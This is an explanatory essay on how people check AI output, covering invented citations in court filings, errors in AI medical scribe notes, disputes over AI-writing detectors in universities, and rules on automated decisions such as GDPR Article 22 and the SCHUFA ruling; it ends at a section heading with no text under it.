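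Charlotin's list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 of the 1,492 concerned people without a lawyer and 587 concerned lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases had led to a professional sanction, such as a suspension, and some entries record just a warning.

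In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing clients before it. *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that she had used AI to draft her submissions. They cited rulings that did not exist, made-up paragraphs of genuine rulings, and real rulings that were irrelevant or contradicted her argument. She admitted that she had not sufficiently checked the citations, which the judges called an understatement. They believed that she had not checked some of them at all, since even a "cursory" look at the court's own database would have exposed many of the errors. The court spent considerable time checking the citations itself.

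Some lawyers check a tool's output with the same tool that made the mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first drew wide attention to the problem, two lawyers cited at least six rulings that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the rulings that ChatGPT had also written. They had used ChatGPT partly because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal rulings.

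*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a similar mistake by a Louisiana lawyer in 2026. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the rulings or misrepresented them, and imposed a $1,000 fine. After the clerk's discovery, the lawyer had good reason to check every other quotation by hand.

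### Fewer cases in 2026

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth had 117 by late November and was on pace for about 200. Some of the latest drop is probably because decisions take time to reach the list. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

If that is the reason, the decline doesn't show that more lawyers are checking, because a model that invents fewer rulings leads to fewer cases even if users check as rarely as before. Charlotin said in April 2026 that the problem persists because AI is "just too good — but not perfect," according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Someone who has found nothing wrong in 50 drafts has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

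The errors may also have become harder to notice. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law, according to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026). Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that when a real ruling is cited for something it does not establish, a reader who skims the ruling can miss the error because the ruling may concern a related area of law. Courts are less likely to notice such errors, so they are less likely to appear on Charlotin's list.

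Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered. Clio, which sells software to law firms, calculates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that there was one documented American case for every 41,000 lawsuits filed since January 2023. This figure is a poor guide to how often people check. It counts only errors that a court noticed, as Clio acknowledges, and compares them with all lawsuits, including those in which nobody used AI or cited a ruling. The relevant comparison is with filings that contained an invented citation before anyone checked them, which nobody has counted.

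### What a fine does to the calculation

The formula for when a check is worth its cost, e × L × d > c, helps explain why some lawyers skip it. Suppose that a filing cites 20 rulings, that looking up each one takes two minutes, and that the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. The check costs $200 and reveals every invented ruling. By Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment, with a median of $3,000. If the lawyer feared only a $3,000 fine, and any filing with an invented ruling was certain to bring one, checking would save money only if more than one filing in 15 contained an invented ruling. If courts caught only half of those filings, the threshold would rise to about two in 15.

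With a good AI tool, far fewer filings than that may contain an invented ruling, so a lawyer who considered only the median fine might rationally skip the check. The true loss is much larger, because a lawyer may also lose the client, the case or the right to practise, and the largest payment in Vaquill's count was about $110,000, for a case in Oregon. If the total loss is $50,000 and the chance of being caught is 50%, checking is worthwhile when more than one filing in 125 contains an invented ruling. This calculation still leaves out the time of judges and opposing lawyers, who check the rulings if the author of the filing doesn't.

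### Can checking use up the time saved?

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) suggests that AI may disappoint lawyers because they have to verify whatever it produces, and the more it does, the more there is to verify. In a summary for the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj hypothesises that the work of checking increases with the efficiency gained, often leaving AI with negligible value.

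How much time an AI tool saves a lawyer depends on what the lawyer checks. Suppose that writing a memo by hand takes six hours, including four spent reading the 12 rulings it cites. An AI tool drafts the memo in minutes. Confirming that all 12 rulings exist takes 24 minutes, so the lawyer saves more than five hours if that is the only check. Reading the rulings as well, to see whether they support the memo, reduces the saving to less than two hours. If the tool gives the exact paragraph for each claim, and reading these takes five minutes per ruling, the lawyer saves nearly five hours but may miss something elsewhere in the ruling.

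In this example, checking doesn't use up the whole saving, because a lawyer working by hand would have had to read the same rulings. It could if many of the citations were wrong and the lawyer had to start the research again. The lawyer who checks least appears to save the most, which is probably a greater danger than AI having no value.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no new empirical evidence and that lawyers use AI for only parts of their work. Both points are fair. The second matters more because a lawyer can quickly check a list of dates from a client's emails against the emails, however long it takes to verify a legal argument.

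LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports that Yuvaraj also doubts that checking software solves the problem, because it carries similar risks. This is too pessimistic about invented rulings. A program that looks up each citation in a database can show the ruling it found, and the lawyer can quickly see whether it is the right one. The objection is stronger for a program that assesses whether a ruling supports an argument, because that assessment is another generated output. Charlotin has built a tool that checks references automatically, so he has an interest in the market for checking software.

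### Notes without a recording

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which transcribe a recorded consultation and draft a medical note from the transcript. Both transcription and drafting can introduce errors. Burke and Schellmann reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Associated Press, October 2024) that Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, sometimes added words nobody had spoken. Researchers who examined more than 13,000 clear audio clips had found 187 such additions. When one speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people. In another transcript, it added a nonexistent drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics."

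A doctor would notice that drug, but might not notice an invented symptom or a plausible dose. Checking the recording would reveal these errors, but the company Nabla erased the audio for what it called data safety reasons. More than 30,000 clinicians had started using its Whisper-based scribe. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

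Nabla replied that its software had processed 9 million consultations and that nobody had ever reported hallucination as a significant issue, according to TechYes (2024). It also had a language model check each note against the transcript and the patient's context, and accepted only facts for which it found definitive proof. This check can catch a fact that the note-writing model made up, but if Whisper has already put an invented sentence in the transcript, that sentence can pass as evidence for the note. Doctors who can't replay the consultation are unlikely to report many inventions, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that there were few.

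Companies and hospitals now follow very different rules. The first two rows of the table come from the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. The other rows come from the companies' own statements on Twofold's product page and in Commure's *Data retention policy*.

| Hospital system or product | Recording | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health | 14 days | 14 days |
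| Microsoft Dragon Copilot | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days |
| Twofold | Discarded after transcription | Until the user deletes it |
| Commure | Six years | Six years |

Most American healthcare institutions delete the transcript once the doctor has approved the note, and many never receive the recording, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's account of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article. The institutions regard these files as a risk. Deletion does protect patients' privacy, since a full recording may include remarks that nobody wants on file.

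When recordings and transcripts are stored only briefly, a doctor who reviews a note the same afternoon can consult the transcript and still remembers the conversation. A patient who finds an error a month later, or another doctor who relies on the note a year later, usually has only the note. Patients typically cannot get the recording or transcript even while it exists.

### Twenty scribes in Ontario

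Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, tested these systems by giving vendors two simulated consultations and having medical professionals review the resulting notes. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), an audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, reports that the notes of all 20 approved vendors contained errors. Nine systems invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

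Two recordings are too few to establish an error rate. The results may also overstate the systems' accuracy, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have run each recording several times. Supply Ontario gave accuracy only 20 of the 530 points in the selection, compared with 159 for the vendor's presence in Ontario, and a vendor could win approval with zero points for accuracy.

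The province therefore depended on doctors to catch the errors. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review each note, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding such a confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into it. Even a compulsory tick box would not prove that a doctor had read the note.

### What doctors change

Editing records come closer to showing what doctors do. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers 960 notes from a trial of an AI scribe. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Specialty explains some of this range, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed far more than family doctors, but personal habits probably explain much of the rest.

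A doctor may leave a note unedited after reading it carefully and finding it correct, or without reading it at all. The kind of edit is a little more informative. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewed 248 notes, adding a median of 50 words to each and deleting nothing from at least half of them. Removing an invented detail would have required deleting or replacing text, so in those notes either the software invented little or the doctors missed what it invented. The additions suggest that many doctors read the notes closely enough to see what was missing, though they may have just added what they always write.

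*For the record*, a survey of research on these tools, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to the survey, omissions are especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page.

Yuvaraj's worry about time applies here too. The emergency department study estimates that typing a finished note would have taken 4.2 minutes, while reading a draft would take 45 seconds. Typing the added words at the same speed would take another 1.4 minutes per note, so the drafts would save about half the time. But in a simulation cited in *For the record*, doctors took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. The two studies used different notes, so the times are not directly comparable, but a doctor who checks a draft against what the patient said may save little or no time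 over typing the note.

Doctors seem to adjust their effort to the stakes. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that doctors whose notes face more scrutiny from insurers and lawyers reported putting more effort into correcting them. Others used the software only for the parts of a note where they trusted it. This is a sensible way to save time if they have learned from experience which parts tend to be wrong, but they can learn this only if they notice the errors.

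### Detectors and sources in daily use

Many teachers act on automated results that they have no means of checking. In a poll by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 43% of US teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they had used an AI-writing detector in the 2024–25 school year, according to The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection tools fail?*. The figure includes teachers who tried a detector once as well as those who ran every essay through one, and it doesn't measure how many spoke to the student before lowering a grade.

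Links in an AI answer give readers a better chance of catching an error only if they open them. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues usually didn't open the sources, even though their task was to answer questions correctly. People may open more or fewer sources when they ask their own questions. Someone choosing a medicine, for example, has much more reason to open a link than someone looking for a recipe.

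### Errors that nobody noticed

An error enters a record only if someone notices and reports it, so court records can miss many errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a legal blog, points out that many invented citations probably go unnoticed and that judges don't mention all those they notice. Most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom appear in the databases Charlotin can search.

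Such gaps make it misleading to compare fields by their number of known errors. Charlotin's list has more than 2,300 cases, while Nabla knew of no significant problem in 9 million consultations. Invented rulings may be well documented mainly because they are easy to expose. An opposing lawyer has a copy of the filing, can look up every ruling in it and gains from finding a false one. By contrast, few people other than the doctor are present at a consultation, and none of them gains from checking the note line by line.

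Two independent checks of the same material allow a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose that opposing lawyers find 40 invented citations in a set of filings, that court clerks separately find 60, and that 30 are on both lists. The lawyers found half of the clerks' 60, so they probably found about half of all the invented citations. The total is then about 80:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \, n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 60}{30} = 80$$

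Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of citations each group found, and m is the number both found. Together the groups found 70 different citations, so they missed about 10. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for anyone to spot, such as a citation to a real ruling that says something slightly different from what the filing claims.

Massachusetts could apply this method to essay marks by comparing the errors teachers report with those its human scorers find, at least for large errors that both would recognise. A hospital could apply it to medical notes by having two people check a sample against the recordings. If the hospital deletes recordings after 14 days, they can check only notes of consultations within that period.

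## Rulings and university rules on automated evidence

When a hospital deletes the recording of a consultation, nobody can check the AI scribe's note against it. An American court considered a similar loss of evidence in *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs because a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. There was no other evidence of drug use, and the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had been able to cross-examine its director, but the Fifth Circuit overturned the dismissals because the controllers should have had the chance to run their own tests.

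The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on this precedent in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a case about teachers whose employer rated them with secret software.

### Houston's value-added scores

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress on standardised tests. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a program that compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far it might be off by chance. If a teacher's pupils fell 4 points short of the average, a standard error of 2.5 would give a score of −1.6, rated "below" average, while a standard error of 1.9 would give −2.1, rated "well below", the lowest of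 five ratings.

In 2012, the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It never came close to that goal, but it removed 20% to 25% of them in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. SAS treated its program as a trade secret and did not show it even to the district. The district admitted that it did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to audit them, and that teachers could not recalculate their own scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did, but could not reproduce the scores either.

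Each score also depended on everyone else's. In a district with three teachers whose pupils gain 10, 12 and 14 points, the average is 12, so the first teacher is 2 points below it. If the 14 was a typing error for 8, the true average is 10 and the first teacher is average, but that teacher could not find the mistake by checking their own results. With 5,000 teachers, the same error would move the average by only about 0.001 points and would rarely matter to anyone else. But a fault in the code could shift thousands of scores at once.

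The district told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's report. The cost argument troubled the court, but the system's "house-of-cards fragility" troubled it more. A teacher would need the data behind all the scores to verify any one of them.

### Why the teachers could go to trial

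Under earlier Fifth Circuit rulings, a public school that wants to dismiss a teacher must give the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Texas law gave teachers a hearing, a representative and the right to cross-examine witnesses, but the court held that these rights were of little use against a number that nobody at the hearing could check.

The court considered the teachers' argument stronger in one respect than the air traffic controllers'. Another laboratory can repeat a drug test on the same urine sample, and cocaine is a physical substance that is either present or absent. Houston's scores were meant to measure effectiveness, which is intangible, by a new method that researchers still disputed, and no outsider could repeat the calculation without the secret code.

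The district objected that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to replicate their scores "down to the last decimal point". But it reported scores to two decimal places, and a teacher with a score of −2.01 received a worse rating than one with −1.99. The district also argued that the teachers could not force SAS to reveal its secrets. The court agreed, but said the district should then give up the policy and SAS could keep its secrets. The district also described the score as only one factor that a hearing officer might consider. The court did not believe that an officer would feel free to ignore the number the district used to define ineffective teachers.

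All of this concerned whether SAS had calculated the scores correctly. The court treated the scores' validity, meaning whether they measure good teaching, as a separate question and ruled against the teachers on it. The teachers argued that it was irrational to use scores that fluctuated widely and were biased against teachers of certain classes. The court replied that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The court also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it violated equal protection.

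On this reasoning, a district may dismiss teachers using a crude measure that the teachers can recalculate, but not a better one that they can't. This distinction makes some sense, because a judge can decide without any statistics whether a teacher had the means to find an error, but is poorly placed to choose between statistical models. In one of the Tennessee rulings that the court cited, for example, a judge accepted scores with a 68% confidence level because a civil trial requires a probability of only a little more than 50%. But a confidence level is not the probability that a particular rating is right, for the same reason that a detector's error rate is not the probability that a flagged essay is innocent.

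The court had only refused to rule for the district on the claim without a trial, and the trial never took place. The district settled in October 2017, paying $237,000 in legal fees and promising not to dismiss teachers based on "unverifiable" value-added scores, as Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. It had ended its contract with SAS the year before.

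An AI-writing detector would pass part of the test that Houston's scores failed, because a student with access to the same version can resubmit the essay and see whether the score is still 98%. But this only repeats the calculation. Retesting a urine sample can check whether it contains cocaine, whereas an essay usually contains no comparable trace of who wrote it.

### The 100% score at Adelphi

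The Constitution's due process rules bind public bodies, so they did not help Orion Newby, a student with autism at Adelphi University, a private institution in New York State. In November 2024, in his first semester, he submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam that a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with. Turnitin's detector gave the essay a score of 100%.

Micah Oelze, who taught the course, gave the essay a zero, met Newby three days later to ask about it, and then reported him for using AI. According to Newsday, Oelze wrote that the essay lacked the voice he associated with Newby or with any college student. The report did not explain how Turnitin calculated the score, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Oelze reported that Newby had admitted at the meeting to using Grammarly, a writing program with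 AI functions, but Newby said he had mentioned only a tutor's help with grammar.

Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and according to Newby both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. The university still found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to expulsion, so the family sued, which cost more than $100,000.

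Judge Randy Sue Marber decided the case, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), on 28 January. New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, and Marber found that Adelphi had done both. The university's code of conduct promised accused students an adviser of their choice, and Newby had none. Michael LaCombe, the academic integrity officer, had not considered the results from the other two detectors. He had also decided Newby's appeal against his own ruling, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

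Marber gave particular weight to an email that Oelze sent Newby the day after the university's finding. Oelze wrote that he had expected LaCombe's office to make its own decision, and advised Newby to reply that AI had not written the essay. In Marber's view, this undermined the accusation. The email can be read more narrowly, since Oelze did not say he had been wrong. But it suggests that the professor was relying on the office to investigate while the office was relying on his report. LaCombe wrote afterwards that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence.

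Marber denied Adelphi's motion to dismiss and, in the same order, granted Newby's petition, annulled the university's finding and ordered it to clear his record, according to the law firm LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026). She did not wait for a formal answer from Adelphi because she thought the papers already set out the facts. She made no finding on who wrote the essay or how accurate Turnitin's detector is. Other accounts differ on how far the case went. Steptoe, another law firm, describes it as a ruling at the motion-to-dismiss stage, which would normally mean only that the lawsuit could continue. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* overstates the ruling by reporting that the court found he had not used AI.

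After the ruling, Adelphi said it was evaluating the decision. By August 2026 there was no sign of an appeal, and Newby was back at the university with a clean record, according to *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS that draws on an interview in *The Times*.

Even if Adelphi had corrected every fault that Marber identified, with an adviser present and a different person hearing the appeal, the panel would still have had one detector score of 100%, two of 0%, and no way to tell which was right. The two 0% results were weak evidence because many detectors often miss machine-written text. The tutors could give much better evidence. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) suggests that Adelphi could have interviewed them and examined the files Newby used to write the essay, and that it probably did neither.

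### An expulsion without a detector

The University of Minnesota won a similar case in October 2025. It had expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, for allegedly using AI in an exam. According to Steptoe, the professor had not used a detector but thought Yang's answers did not match his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. A federal judge dismissed Yang's lawsuit because he had received detailed notice of the allegations, had an advocate, and could present evidence and appeal. The judge did not have to decide whether Yang had used AI.

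A professor's impression of a student's style may be less reliable than a good detector, and nobody has measured how often such impressions are wrong. But the remark about ideas from outside the course gave Yang something specific to answer. A student can name the book or lecture where an idea came from, and the panel can look it up. Steptoe recommends that universities let students challenge a detector's reliability at the hearing, but this would give a wrongly flagged student nothing as specific to answer.

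### Complaints to the ombudsman

Students in England and Wales can take complaints about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA) free of charge and without paying for a lawyer. On 15 July 2025, the OIA published summaries of six cases involving alleged AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). The OIA receives few such complaints and chose these cases for their lessons, so they don't show how often universities decide such cases wrongly.

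The OIA's *Casework note*, which accompanied the summaries, puts the burden of proof on the university. The university must share all its evidence, including detector reports, with the student before any meeting, and should weigh a detector's result against other information.

In one case in *AI and academic misconduct*, a panel gave an autistic student a mark of zero. The student had submitted notes and an account of how they planned the essay. The panel did not rely on the detector alone, since it read the essay carefully and compared it with the student's other work. But it did not properly consider the student's notes, and did not tell the student which other essays it was using. The OIA upheld the complaint, and when the university reconsidered, it decided there had been no misconduct.

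The same software had flagged another of the student's essays before, and the university had accepted that the student wrote it. That earlier false flag should have counted for a good deal in the student's favor. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags half of the essays by one student in 100 and 1% of the essays by everyone else. A single known false flag raises the chance that a student belongs to the frequently flagged group from 1% to 34%. The chance that the student's next honest essay will be flagged is then about 17%, far above the average false-flag rate that a vendor would advertise.

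The OIA also upheld a complaint by an international student whom the university had questioned about submitted coursework in a viva, an oral examination. The examiners decided that the student did not understand the coursework well enough to have written it. The student replied that a lot of time had passed since submission. The OIA objected that the university had not shared its evidence beforehand and that the examiners had asked only about the subject, not about how the student had done the work.

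In another case, a panel claimed that a student had admitted in a viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA read the full transcript and found that the student had described using Google to look up synonyms. Newby and his professor had a similar disagreement, but no transcript to settle it. In the OIA case, the university had also failed to ask for notes and drafts, as its own rules required, or to consider that the detector might be less reliable for someone writing in a second language. The OIA upheld the complaint only in part, because the panel had also reasonably found that another person had helped the student more than the proofreading rules allowed.

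A postgraduate student submitted an essay with references that did not exist, which the university treated as a strong sign of AI use. The student blamed poor record-keeping and produced the correct sources along with earlier versions of the essay. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why this evidence did not persuade it, and the university offered to reconsider. Anyone could check that the references were false, but this check could not show whether AI or poor record-keeping was the cause. The earlier versions could help with that question, for instance if an early draft had the right title and a later one had a garbled version.

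Two complaints failed. In one, a student who had not declared on the form that they used AI for a dissertation admitted it in a viva, then complained of getting no credit for honesty. The OIA found the university's decision reasonable because the university had also considered draft notes and the student's written and spoken replies, and had clearly explained its rules beforehand.

In the other unsuccessful complaint, the student relied on an AI detector, whereas usually the university does. The MBA student thought the feedback on a dissertation was too generic to be useful, and submitted a detector's result as evidence that AI had written part of the feedback. The university answered that markers used a standard template and that AI detectors do not give conclusive results. The OIA considered it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to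 the detector's result.

If a marker's account can outweigh a detector, a student's account should be able to as well. The university had some further support, since a second marker had assessed the dissertation and an external examiner had approved the standard of marking. This showed that the mark was sound, but not who had written the feedback. The student didn't need a detector to make the main point, because anyone can read feedback and see whether it is generic. The OIA could not take up that question because its rules do not allow it to review academic judgement.

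### Switching detectors off

The University of Waterloo in Canada and Curtin University in Australia have switched off AI detection but still use text matching. Vanderbilt, Yale and Johns Hopkins do not let teachers use AI detectors as evidence against students, according to Dagens PS.

Switching off the detector doesn't end the accusations, because teachers still notice essays that seem too polished. People are not good at recognising machine-written text either, so a university may be exchanging weak evidence with a known error rate for evidence with an unknown one. Some students may also feel freer to use AI. Jim Samuel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually difficult to be sure someone has used AI, but that doing nothing would be very counterproductive if students concluded they could get away with it.

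The best argument for keeping a detector is that it helps teachers decide which students to question. If two examiners spend 20 minutes questioning each of 200 students, the vivas take 133 hours of staff time. If they question only the 12 students whom a detector flags, they need 8 hours. But people can easily start treating a lead as a conclusion, as they can with a face recognition match. Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student, but at Adelphi the student received a zero before the meeting.

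HEPI's *Catching the wrong students*, published in July 2026, argues that universities should stop using detection as primary evidence until independent researchers have validated the tools, and that no score alone should lead to disciplinary action. The second demand has the stronger case, because a detector's success in independent tests doesn't make its score easier for a student to rebut. But the OIA's cases suggest that even this demand would not be enough, because in most of them the university had considered more than a score and mishandled the other evidence.

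### Vivas

A viva tests what a student knows at the time, not who wrote the essay months earlier. A student who used a chatbot to write the essay can study it the night before, while an honest student may have forgotten the details. The OIA therefore tells universities to consider how much time has passed and to ask about how the student prepared the work as well as its content.

Delaying a viva can make a bad performance much weaker evidence that the student used AI. Suppose that 10% of honest students and 60% of those who used AI would do badly in a viva held in the week of submission. A bad performance then multiplies the odds that the student used AI by six. If the figures four months later are 40% and 70%, a bad performance multiplies the odds by only 1.75, even though it may look just as bad to the examiners.

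A recording or transcript at least lets others check what the student said, as the case of the misreported admission shows. Vivas take a lot of staff time, and *AI higher education navigating the policy maze*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, predicts that this will strain universities further. James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, points to software that conducts oral exams and assesses the answers as the student speaks. This would save time, but the assessment would again be a generated verdict, and a teacher would have to listen to the recording to check it.

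Online oral exams also need protection against AI. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles said they had to take an oral video exam in one course with their arms crossed or behind their heads so they couldn't type, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside college AI cheating wars* (2026).

### Drafts and version histories

The Los Angeles Times also reports that some students now document every draft without being asked, in case someone accuses them later. Drafts are better evidence of authorship than a viva because they date from the time of writing. A teacher can see an argument change, a paragraph move or a mistake disappear across drafts. The autistic student's notes and the postgraduate's earlier versions were both evidence that their universities could examine.

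A file's edit history can wrongly suggest either that a student cheated or that they didn't. If 1,500 words appear within a minute, the student may have pasted them from a chatbot or from their own notes in another program. Slow, steady typing shows only that someone typed the words, and a student can copy a chatbot's answer by hand from a second screen. An AI agent can also imitate the revisions. The OIA asks universities to explain what they think a file's metadata shows and to let the student respond. A student who pasted from their own notes could then produce them, if they still exist.

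If an assignment requires drafts, students know from the start what to keep, and missing drafts are stronger evidence of a problem. But requiring a complete record of everyone's writing subjects honest students to constant monitoring. Students who dictate or draft on paper will also have a less complete record than those who type everything into one document.

### Supervised work and two lanes

If students write in a supervised room without AI, nobody has to work out afterwards who wrote the text. In November 2026, the Office for Students, which regulates higher education in England, recommended this kind of secure assessment as often the most effective approach. *Making AI work for students* (2026), which the regulator wrote with the charity Advance HE, draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff between June and September. McVitty (2026) notes in *OfS and Advance HE assess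 the state of the sector* that they came from at least 127 institutions and that 91 of them were students or student representatives.

The researchers conclude that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without the knowledge it is meant to test. They also found that detectors do not identify AI use consistently, and that it is usually impossible to prove whether a student followed the university's AI rules. Students described classmates who finished an assignment in minutes and later could not remember basic details of it, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *94 procent van de studenten gebruikt AI* (2026), a Dutch report on the research.

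Conversations with volunteers can't show how common this is, and students may exaggerate what others get away with. The finding on detectors also needs qualifying, since the best ones now rarely flag human writing in tests, though they can still miss much AI text. The finding on AI rules is the most important, and it would hold even with a perfect detector. Many universities use a traffic-light system, in which an amber assignment might allow AI for generating ideas but not for writing. A detector could show at most that a chatbot had produced some of the wording, not where the ideas came from, so nobody can check whether a student has followed the part of the amber rule about ideas.

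The University of Bath avoids such rules with a two-lane model, which it adopted from Sydney in September 2026. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) explain in *Making AI work for students* that every assessment either takes place in a closed environment without AI or assumes that students will use it. Supervision shows who did the work in the closed lane. In the open lane, the university no longer needs to know who did it, but has to set tasks that a chatbot can't complete well on its own, and these may become harder to find as models improve. Teachers can still check the references and figures in an open-lane essay, whether they came from the student or a chatbot.

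Supervised exams reveal little about whether a student can plan a long project, find sources or revise a draft over several weeks. They suit students who think quickly under pressure, and universities have to adjust them for disabled students. Online supervision is much less secure than supervision in a hall. In another course at the University of California, Los Angeles, the professor told students to keep their cameras on and place a mirror behind them that reflected their whole desk.

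A dissertation fits neither lane easily, because it takes months and the university wants to know that the student did the research. Marking it in stages, with a short discussion at each one, would spread the evidence over the whole period and avoid a single late viva, but universities are short of the staff time this takes. McVitty found the report's conclusions fairly obvious and its practical examples too few, at a time when many universities have little money for redesign. Universities without reliable assessment could also risk their registration with the regulator, and Welingelichte Kringen reports that possible penalties include fines and the loss of public funding.

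## Laws on human review and machine evidence

Laws on automated results mostly require a person to take part in the decision or limit what evidence a court may hear. Both kinds of rule protect people only if someone can notice that a result is wrong. A university can observe students' work directly by moving its exams into a supervised room, but a bank must decide whether to grant a loan before it can see whether the borrower repays it.

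### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

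Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, so the affected person loses these rights once a person takes part in the decision. An organisation might therefore try to escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm". European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 guidelines, under which a token gesture doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement.

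The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test to Uber in 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the software's findings. The court considered the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what knowledge or qualifications the staff had.

A lecturer who is free to overrule a score of 98% would probably pass such a test, even though rereading the essay will hardly ever reveal an error. The guidelines come closest to requiring a real check where they mention all the relevant data, which for an essay could include the student's drafts.

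### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving OQ's score. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

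The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the law would have had a gap, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score and the bank, which had not calculated it, could not.

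After SCHUFA, having a person at the end of the process is not enough to avoid Article 22. A court has to look at how much that person relied on the score, which is hard to establish. If a university panel finds against 196 of 200 flagged students, it may be copying the detector. But if 98% of the flags are right, a panel that investigated every case perfectly would also find against 196.

It is an open question whether the ruling covers AI-writing detectors. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, so data protection law applies in principle to student essays. But SCHUFA's score predicts what a person will do, while a detector classifies a text. A vendor's warning not to rely on the score alone would not settle the question, because whether the ruling applies depends on how the recipient actually uses the score.

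### Explanations for the affected person

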